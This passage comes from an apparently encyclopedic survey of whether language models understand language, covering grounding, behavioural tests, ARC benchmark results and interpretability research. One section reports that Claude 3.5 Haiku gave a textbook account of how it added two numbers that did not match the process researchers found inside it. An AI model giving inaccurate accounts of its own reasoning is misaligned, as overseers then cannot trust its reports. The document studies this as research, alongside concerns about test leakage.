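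Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the inferential account for words such as "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences they allow. For other words, they object that countless networks of inferences are internally consistent, so something outside the network has to connect one of them to our world. Some defenders of inferential accounts follow Wilfrid Sellars and answer that meaning also includes steps from perception to language and from language to action. On this view, the step from seeing a tomato to saying "that's red" is part of the meaning of "red", so a text-only model has only part of that meaning.

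The accounts differ most over an imaginary case in which a random-number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained chatbot. The copy would give the same answers as the original, but it would never have been trained.

| Network | Causal account | Functional account | Inferential account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | About red, through human writers | Doubtful, except in narrow domains | About red, or partly so if perception counts |
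| Trained further for accurate answers | About red, through human writers | About red, if accuracy is what training selected for | Same as above |
| Identical copy made by chance | About red only if present-day links to writers are enough | Not about red | The same as the original |

No experiment on the original and the copy could distinguish them, since they would behave identically and have identical internal states. So the disagreement is partly about the purpose of attributing content to those states. Someone can ignore a network's history when predicting its answers, but has more reason to consider it when asking what counts as a mistake and why the network has the states it does.

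Bender and Koller's general claim looks too strong on all three accounts, since training on text can give a state at least some of what each account requires. But none of the accounts shows that a system understands just because its states have content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the argument, defends only the claim that models' states and outputs can be about the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One reasonable answer is that it removes an objection. If a model's states were about nothing, the model could not be right or wrong about anything, and there would be no reason to ask how well it understood.

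### Images, cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera to a model is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect its words to things. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would still be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text, and its states might track only patterns in the recordings. The recordings would differ from text in degree, because they would contain far more information about the world.

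Experiments can show how training on images changes a model's predictions, though not whether its internal states have content. Images probably help correct for what people leave out when they write. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because readers expect it, but they are more likely to mention the colour of a green one. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues compared models' predictions with the colours people gave for 521 common objects. The text-only models' predictions matched the frequencies in text better than they matched people's answers. Models also trained on images came closer to people's answers. All of these models were small by current standards, and a large text-only model may learn the usual colour of bananas from other passages.

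Newer studies suggest that the effect of training on images depends on the kind of knowledge. In a 2025 study, Yulu Qin and colleagues compared text-only language models with versions further trained on images. The versions trained on images often did better at text questions that required category knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. But the researchers found no significant difference in the category knowledge itself. The models differed in how they represented the questions, so training on images seems to have helped them use what they already knew. Images may matter more for sensory knowledge, since the models trained on them came closer to people's visual ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues.

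In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), Ethan Nadler and colleagues asked people with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and ChatGPT to associate colours with words and interpret colour metaphors. Colour-blind people gave associations much like those of people with ordinary colour vision, so a lot of this knowledge apparently doesn't depend on seeing colours normally. Painters were better than other people at interpreting unfamiliar metaphors, and ChatGPT had more trouble with them than people did. Experience of working with colours may help people use colour words in new ways, although painters could differ from other people in other respects.

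In a more recent post about their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model does not gain new content merely by sending commands to a separate program that controls a robot. They see more promise in vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. These networks train on images, language, and the robot's position and movements together, so training can favour a state because it helps the robot act successfully. The robot's errors can then concern real objects, as when it is told to fetch the red cup and brings the orange one.

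There is some evidence that such networks use the same internal states for words and movements. In a 2025 study of two of them, OpenVLA and π0, Bear Häon and colleagues found internal directions associated with words for speed and direction of movement. Strengthening or weakening these internal directions changed how a robot moved, both in simulation and with a real mechanical arm. This is the same kind of intervention as the one on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it changed movement instead of text. The study does not show whether the robot training changed what the words represent or only attached movements to representations the language model already had.

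Much robot training also rewards the network for matching the movements of people who operate the robot by remote control, which resembles predicting people's words. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence reported a version called π*0.6 that also learned from its own successes and failures. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. This is closer to the selection by real results that functional accounts require. But the company measured performance, not how the network's representations changed. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same network, one on recordings and one on its own attempts, and compare their internal states for words such as "red" and "heavy".

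### The view that understanding requires consciousness

Some philosophers think even a robot with perfectly grounded states might lack conscious experience, which they consider essential. Searle eventually made consciousness central to his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject his link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Harnad suggested that meaning might require consciousness as well as the ability to pick out what words refer to.

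One reason for the view comes from ordinary experience. Galen Strawson compares two men listening to the news in French, one of whom speaks only French and the other only English. They hear the same sounds, but the experience is quite different for the man who understands them. Strawson takes this to show that understanding involves an experience beyond the sounds and any images that go with them. Another reason is that the other accounts of content don't seem to settle what a state represents, since a network's relations, causes and history may all be compatible with several interpretations of its state for "red". Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that the conscious experience of thinking about something can itself determine what the thought is about, without anyone having to interpret it.

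Critics can answer that the experience of understanding usually accompanies understanding without being part of it. A sleeping engineer still understands bridges, and someone can feel that they understand a sentence they have misread. Defenders can reply that the engineer's knowledge counts as understanding only because it can become conscious when she wakes. They can also say that experience is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, which accounts for the misread sentence. These replies make the view consistent, but they don't show that a system with all the engineer's abilities and no experience would fail to understand bridges. Whether someone accepts that it would fail depends largely on what they already think understanding is.

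On this view, no result about concepts, context or performance could settle whether a machine understands. Suppose a robot had an accurate model of bridges, noticed every relevant fact about a new one and correctly predicted when it would collapse. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept all of this and still ask whether the robot was conscious. Which evidence could answer that would depend on the correct theory of consciousness. If consciousness depends on how information moves through a system, examining a network's design might help, but if it depends on living tissue, even a perfect record of the network's calculations would not.

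## What behaviour can show when the process is hidden

Most people who use a language model see only its answers. Many companies keep their models' weights private, and even someone with access to them would find billions of numbers rather than a line of argument. This inability to follow how a system produces its outputs is called opacity. It leaves people to judge understanding from behaviour, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

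### The Turing test and a very large table

Turing thought "Can machines think?" was too vague a question and suggested a game instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and tries to tell which is which. Turing was willing to count success as enough for intelligence, but he did not think it was necessary, since a thinking machine might lose because its style gave it away.

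Human judges are a weak point in conversation tests. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it replied with one of its stock questions about fathers. Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Modern systems do far better. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person, when it was told to play a certain kind of person.

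Block therefore considered defining intelligence without judges, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody happens to make. This capacity is much harder to fake. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation.

Block's answer was to imagine a machine that looks up its replies in a table. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1956.) A person can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every possible opening remark with a sensible reply, then every possible response to that reply, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply stored there. It would pass any hour-long test, yet Block thought it obviously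 had no intelligence.

If Block is right, good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, and presumably not understanding either, because how a system produces its replies also matters. The process need not resemble ours. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says calling them unintelligent for that reason would be crude chauvinism. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. For example, such a machine could not discuss news that broke after the programmers finished the table.

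The table is also physically impossible. Take a single message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each word has 10,000 possibilities, so the number of messages is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most possible 100-word messages are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ messages, or 10²⁰ for every atom.

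Freeborn notes that sceptics have called language models "blockheads" after Block's machine. The comparison can't be literally true, because GPT-3's weights take up about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, far too few for a full lookup table. If a system of that size responds sensibly to a wide range of messages that nobody could have predicted, it must be using regularities in language or in the world, which is compression in Freeborn's sense. Broad success is therefore evidence against memorising, but not proof.

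But a tester asks thousands of questions, not 10¹⁰⁰, and a table of a few thousand answers fits on a phone. Published tests often end up in training data. The argument from size works only if the developers did not have the questions in advance and the training data did not contain them.

Compression also doesn't show which regularity a system has found. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reacting to small movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. Trott sees the same danger in language tests in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022). BERT's use of the word "not" was an example of this problem.

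Trott separates people who rule out understanding in advance from people who apply a "duck test", on which anything that behaves as if it understands probably does. The first group must dismiss every comprehension test a model passes as a bad test, even ones that schools rely on. Duck testers have to say how many tests are enough, and any number will seem arbitrary. Trott still leans towards the duck test, provided there are many tests of different kinds.

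### Changes that should not matter

Testers can expose a shallow rule with the robustness test from Freeborn's definition. Let p̂(S, ω) be the answer that system S gives about a property p in situation ω, and let π be a change to the situation that leaves p as it was. A robust system satisfies

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)).

One puzzle used in such research shows a row of coloured squares, and the solver must name the middle colour. A language model usually receives the colours as code numbers. Suppose blue is 1, red is 2 and green is 3, and the row is blue, red, green. One solver takes the middle square, and another takes the second-smallest code. The change π gives red the code 7 instead of 2.

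| Code for red | Row as the model receives it | Solver that takes the middle square | Solver that takes the second-smallest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | red | red |
| 7 | 1, 7, 3 | red | green |

Both solvers are right at first, but only the one that uses position passes the robustness test, which assumes that the codes are arbitrary. If the numbers were the prices of three houses and the task was to find the middle price, changing a 2 to a 7 should change the answer. The solver that takes the second-smallest number would then be right both times, and the one that takes the middle square would be wrong after the change. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 fit either task, so somebody has to decide which changes matter before running the test.

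A system should also change its answer when something relevant changes. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs by showing them a sweet box with a pencil inside and asking what a friend who has not looked will think it contains. In 2023 Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a version in which a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe it was full of chocolate. Newer models that write out their reasoning do better on such altered tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that they failed completely on only two of the types of alteration it tested, and suggests that these are the ones that require picturing the scene.

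### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption works for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand haikus, but people misunderstand them in only a few. Someone who thinks the second line has eight syllables instead of seven will define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly, so one good question reveals the mistake.

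They make this precise as follows. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every valid example or definition and 0 to every invalid one. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions K is a "keystone" if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K implies f = f*, for every f in H.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, but this guarantee covers only interpretations in H. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, they can answer every question correctly and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that supposedly consisted of façades.

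Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then had them use the concepts they had defined correctly. When the models judged whether something was an example of a concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

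*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. That is fair for the judgement task, but the post also halves the 40% figures, which the researchers had not doubled. Its better objection is that the study did not test people. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't apply them, and plenty of people who can define iambic pentameter would struggle to write a line of it. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that some of the models' mistakes are ones that nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, and found that passing it made success on further questions only modestly more likely. The post concludes that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, which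 seems right, though without a human comparison they cannot show how unusual the gap is.

The same study asked models to produce an example of a concept and later, in a separate query, to judge it. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its example in about 32% of cases, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, so this kind of inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models. But reasoning does not prevent every mistake about definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model mentioned the flaw in a falsified definition while working through the question, then accepted the definition anyway. Sixty-nine of the false definitions fooled every model tested, although some would probably fool people too.

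### Right answers from unintended rules

A system can also get the right answer by using a rule that the test's designers didn't intend. To find out how often this happens, researchers need puzzles whose rules they know, such as those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection organised around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was still far behind people on ConceptARC.

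Two years later, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 ConceptARC puzzles (Beger, Yi et al., 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). They asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid, and had already collected rules from people for comparison. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples but missed the intended idea, and those that did not fit the examples.

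o3 got 76% of the grids right when it received them as numbers and could run programs, slightly more than the 73% people got from pictures. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the code numbers of their colours, and remove the first two. Claude solved the puzzle about the middle colour with a rule much like picking the colour with the second-smallest code number.

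The human data limit how much this shows. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the colours as numbers, so nobody knows whether they would have used the codes if they had. Beger and colleagues accept these limits. They argue that others had taken high scores on the number version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that the scores alone don't support that.

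It is also uncertain whether a model used the rule it stated. The grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases checked. This makes the rules decent evidence of the model's method, but a model could produce a grid by one method and describe a different one.

Scores can understate a system's grasp of a concept as well as overstate it. When it received pictures, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Some of its failures came from misjudging the size of the grid, which has little to do with the concept being tested.

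### Retests on newer models

By 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on the original ARC test. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined the two lines of research by asking models to use each puzzle's rule in five ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

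The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. On 400 public puzzles, they got between 63% and 89% right in the usual format, but passed all five uses for 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The ranking also changed. Claude was 24 points ahead of Kimi in the usual format, but about level with it on all five uses. On 50 new puzzles, every model fell to between 1% and 8%.

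Part of the drop comes from requiring success on all five uses, since a solver that passed each use 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. On the public puzzles, the models scored 7 to 19 points higher than multiplying their separate scores would give, because they tended to pass or fail a puzzle as a whole, as would be expected if they had grasped some rules and not others. But models that had written a working program for a rule still sometimes misapplied the rule elsewhere. They were given each task in a fresh conversation, without the program, and mostly at low reasoning effort, so the test may understate what they can do with more time or with notes.

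There is also no human score to compare with the 1% to 8%. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual format, but they didn't measure how many people could manage all five uses.

*PotARCin* also shows how much test results depend on which variations of a puzzle count as following the same rule. In one puzzle, every row of a 3 × 3 grid has one grey square, and its position determines the new colour of the row. The examples fit both this rule and a wider one that covers wider grids by dividing each row into thirds. The researchers decided that a solver could not reasonably infer the wider rule, so they left such variations out of the main test. When they included variations of this kind across the puzzles, the share of correct programs fell to about 3%, a result that would have made every model look very poor.

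Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles, which models could not have seen in training, and gave each puzzle ten test grids. They then tested models with public weights. The most accurate got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors were spread at random, a model with 63.5% accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. So the models seem to have found a reliable rule for a fair number of puzzles and something partly right for many others. A single test grid per puzzle would have hidden this difference.

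### One model with two scores

The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed examples with small interactive environments without instructions. A solver has to work out what its actions do and what its goal is by trying things. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%.

A low score like that soon goes out of date, because both the models and their harnesses change. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Suppose a model scored 60% on such a test with a standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 95% with one its developer had designed to manage what stays in the model's input.

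The weights would be the same in both cases, so the 35-point gap could not come from a difference in what the model had learned. The second harness might have done part of the work, such as keeping track of what the model had already tried. Or the standard harness might have obstructed an ability the model already had, just as a mathematician without paper will make mistakes in a long calculation. It would not be clear from the scores alone which explanation was right, or how much each contributed.

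Anyone who infers understanding from a score therefore has to specify which system they think understands. The 95% score might be good evidence about the model combined with its developer's harness, but it would be weaker evidence about the model alone. The lower score would not isolate the model either, because that test also used a harness.

### Other people's minds are hidden too

We can't see another person's understanding any more than we can see a machine's. Turing pointed out in 1950 that we can't be certain other people think, but we politely assume they do. If behaviour is enough to credit a colleague with understanding, it seems unfair to ask more of a machine.

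Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, go further and treat understanding as something we attribute to others because doing so helps us predict what they will do without knowing anything about their brains. On this view, the question is when it becomes sensible to describe a machine as understanding, and there is no separate question of whether it "really" does. They also point out that people often make logical errors, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot think.

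We know a great deal about people before we test them. A driving test takes less than an hour and does not check whether the candidate would brake for someone in a chicken costume. The examiner can take that for granted, because the candidate has seen people in odd clothes since childhood and has a visual system much like the examiner's. An automated car that drives the same route perfectly might fail to recognise a person in the costume. Its developers need to test for that separately, along with many other things that examiners have never had to consider.

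According to the keystone argument, this is reasonable and not just prejudice. People have similar bodies and upbringings, so they tend to misunderstand things in a fairly small number of ways, which teachers have had centuries to learn. Machines learn from different data by a different process, so they may misunderstand things in other ways. Van Dijk and colleagues note that it can be unclear what a test measures when a machine takes it. In the test with the pencil in the sweet box, a child has to set aside what she knows and answer according to what her friend believes. A language model might instead match the wording of the question to similar passages, which a child is unlikely to do.

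When a machine fails a test designed for people, we also can't draw the same conclusion we would draw about a person. An adult who could not count the r's in "strawberry" would probably struggle with algebra, but a language model that miscounts them may be very good at it.

Something can earn our trust without sharing our biology. We would come to credit Block's Martians with understanding after years of trade and argument, although we share no ancestors with them. Researchers can gain comparable experience of machines by learning which successes go together and which mistakes are typical, and by designing tests around those patterns. But the machines keep changing. A new model may have different weaknesses from the last one, so testers have to establish again how far they can trust its scores.

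### When a tested record is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a system understands. A post office needs a machine that reads addresses correctly. If past letters are a fair sample of future ones, the machine's error rate will stay about the same, whatever goes on inside it.

There is a simple formula for how much a clean record proves. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without an error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

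p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 cases without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million error-free cases. Because showing a tenfold lower error rate takes ten times as many cases, a track record is a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

Sometimes even a track record is unnecessary because people can check each answer. If a program proposes factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check. A chemist who tests every molecule a model proposes only needs it to suggest good ones often enough to justify the testing, whether or not it understands chemistry.

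The formula holds only while the cases come from the same source. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies X-rays. A high score supports a prediction about similar X-rays, but nobody takes it to show that the program understands vision. If the hospital buys a new scanner or a new lung disease appears, the old score may no longer apply. Freeborn warns that systems that are accurate only within the range of their training data can fail catastrophically outside it. Acting on the predictions can also change the conditions, as would have happened if hospitals had sent home pneumonia patients who had asthma.

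People who want to exploit a system create another problem, because they don't choose their cases at random. A spam filter may catch 99.9% of last month's messages, but spammers will look for the kind it misses and send many of them.

An experienced doctor who understands why a sign usually points to pneumonia can still misdiagnose a new disease, but she has a chance of recognising when the sign no longer points to pneumonia, and she can say what else she would need to know. A record of a system's past successes doesn't explain why it succeeded, so it cannot show which changes will make the system fail. A hospital can partly make up for this by continually checking the system's results, as long as the results arrive soon enough and the errors made in the meantime are tolerable.

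For some tasks, a system's behaviour in tests can't show whether it will be right in use. A program that advises operators during nuclear accidents will have almost no record of real ones, and simulations include only what engineers thought to put in. The operators would need some reason besides its test score to trust its advice in an accident that nobody simulated.

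## What examining the internal process adds

Engineers could give the operators a better reason for trust by showing how the program reaches its advice and why the same method should work in an accident that nobody simulated. Whether they can do this depends on what hides the process. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company may keep its program secret, the people affected may lack the training to read it, or the program may work in a way that does not match human reasoning, so that even its designers cannot follow it.

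Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what networks compute internally, to try to reduce the mismatch between that computation and human reasoning. A court order can end secrecy about a system, and teaching can give people the training they lack, but neither removes the mismatch.

### What a probe can establish

The simplest probe calculates w · x + b, where x is a network's internal state. Researchers choose a property, such as whether a text mentions a politician, and training adjusts w and b until the result is positive when the property is present and negative otherwise. If the probe also works on new inputs, the internal state contains information about that property, but this does not show that the network uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with a climate model, which may have no variable for jet streams. Someone who knows what jet streams are could find them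 in the model's data, but nobody would say that the program understands them.

A powerful probe may also learn to predict a property itself rather than read it from the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network cannot contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Its success with real properties is then weaker evidence that the network represents those properties.

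Beckmann and Queloz plotted the Othello network's internal directions for the 64 squares in two dimensions. Neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, so the plot resembled the board. But in an earlier control, Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained probes on random mixtures of the moves, without a trained network, and found a weaker, more jumbled version of this layout. Some of the layout may therefore come from the probing method. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this and add that they did not test whether the network uses the layout.

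Interventions directly test whether a network uses information, and they can show what it uses the information for. Li and colleagues changed one square of the internal board at a time and measured how much each change weakened the network's preferred move. In a network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal mattered most. In a network trained on championship games, distant squares mattered too, as they do for expert players. A probe could have recovered the whole board from either network without revealing this difference.

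### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, computes a sum. They built a substitute for parts of the model from features that people can interpret, traced how those features influenced one another, and checked the results by intervening on the original model.

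When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer (about 92, according to Beckmann and Queloz). Another uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had found the answer. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This method is correct, but the researchers had found a different process inside the model. Claude had probably learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and learned to explain addition separately, from texts in which people explain it. A model's explanation can therefore be correct about arithmetic but wrong about how the model got its answer.

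People also give reasons that did not influence their choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on quality, and nobody mentioned position. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the photograph they had not chosen.

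So a false report of this kind does not by itself show that Claude fails to understand addition. But people who add on paper can usually report the carrying accurately, because they did it deliberately, one step at a time. The more useful comparison is between the processes a system can report and those it cannot.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a way to look for that division inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the method the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the model's state at layer ℓ for token t, and let h(final, t′) be its state at the last layer for that token or a later one. The researchers calculate

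J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. They multiply a state by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token a score. The result is a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to a single text.

In one test, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. Each word has its own direction, and the researchers then swapped the state's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, if the spider direction were (1, 0, 0) and the ant direction (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). After the swap, the model answered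 6.

The spider direction might have contained part of the answer 8, so the researchers also tested exchanging the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then finds its number of legs. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, exchanges produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

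The same technique shows that information can be present during a task without being used for it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had detected "Spanish" during all of these tasks, so anyone relying on its readings alone could have concluded that the model used the word for each of them.

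The lens can also miss information the model uses. When the model continued a text with regular line lengths, it started new lines in about the right places, although the lens showed no character counts. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and affected the answer.

The main result is that a small part of the model's activity is responsible for much of its reporting and its reasoning through unstated steps. The states the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Suppressing the strongest of them barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests or judgements of grammar, but seriously impaired translation and answers to two-step questions. The researchers compare this part to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at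 once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

These experiments also show that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal states. When the researchers inserted the direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts, it reported lightning. The researchers suggest that models may calculate with small whole numbers outside the workspace, which could explain why Claude described carrying instead of its real method, but they did not test this. Outsiders can try the method on models with public weights, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to do with a small example, but they cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are secret.

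### Concepts, facts and principles

Finding a mechanism does not settle whether it amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a network connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. Understanding the state of the world connects separate things into facts. A layer's weights can turn the bridge's direction partly into a direction for San Francisco, so a mention of the bridge also activates a representation of its location. A connection like this stays fixed after training, but the Othello network also updates its facts about the board after every move. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a procedure that produces them. The network that adds by rotation has reached this tier, because it computes every sum in the table with one method.

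A general procedure is not always a principle. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later uses the name "Michael" again. One attention calculation has already marked "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". A later calculation finds the token with that mark and makes "Jordan" more likely to come next. This works equally well for invented names and even random tokens. Beckmann and Queloz place this procedure below principled understanding because it repeats a sequence without connecting any facts.

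Learning a principle in training is different from discovering one during use. The addition network keeps its method after training but cannot work out a new one. ARC puzzles test whether a system can discover a rule during use.

### Many mechanisms at once

Language models keep using simpler methods even after they reach the higher of these tiers. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that memorised fragments, rules of thumb and general procedures operate side by side, often on the same question. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" strengthen the features for several sports, including football. The name separately strengthens the feature for basketball and weakens those for the other sports.

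The Othello network also uses rules of thumb as well as its internal board. Some of its units track how far the game has progressed and raise the probability of moves that are common at that stage, such as edge moves late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its board in the last few moves, and suggested that simpler rules are good enough once few squares remain.

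In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues looked for the same mixture across whole models. They measured how sharply a model's average error rises when its weights change. Changing weights that many inputs use raises the error on all of those inputs, whereas changing weights that store one passage affects the error only on that passage, so the average hardly changes. When the researchers removed weights that store single passages, the model largely lost its ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

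A model's mechanisms sometimes conflict. Other researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, whatever its content. Models were still less likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The absurd content activated other mechanisms that overrode the logical one. Finding a good mechanism therefore shows that a model can do something, but not that it will do it reliably.

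### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn reaches a related conclusion about neural networks in general. His fractured understanding hypothesis is that they often understand things in his systematic sense but fall short of an ideal that scientists and philosophers have long favoured. A theory that meets this ideal uses symbols people can inspect and manipulate, derives what it describes from something more basic, and covers many cases with a few principles, as Newton's laws do. Freeborn argues that networks use variables that fit their subject awkwardly, do not clearly derive their results from anything more basic, and rely on many fragments that each work locally.

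One of his four examples is a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. He describes it with the function

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7²,

which is negative inside the dough, zero on its surface and positive everywhere else. At (2, 0, 0), in the middle of the dough, F is −0.49. At (2.7, 0, 0), on the outer edge, it is 0, and at (0, 0, 0), in the centre of the hole, it is 4 − 0.49 = 3.51. Freeborn trained a small network to predict F at points on a regular grid. Each training example gave the position of one point and the value of F there, and none of them mentioned a hole.

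A fixed program then finds the surface on which the trained network's output is zero, covers it with small flat faces and counts its holes. For a closed surface in one piece, with V corners, E edges, F faces and g holes,

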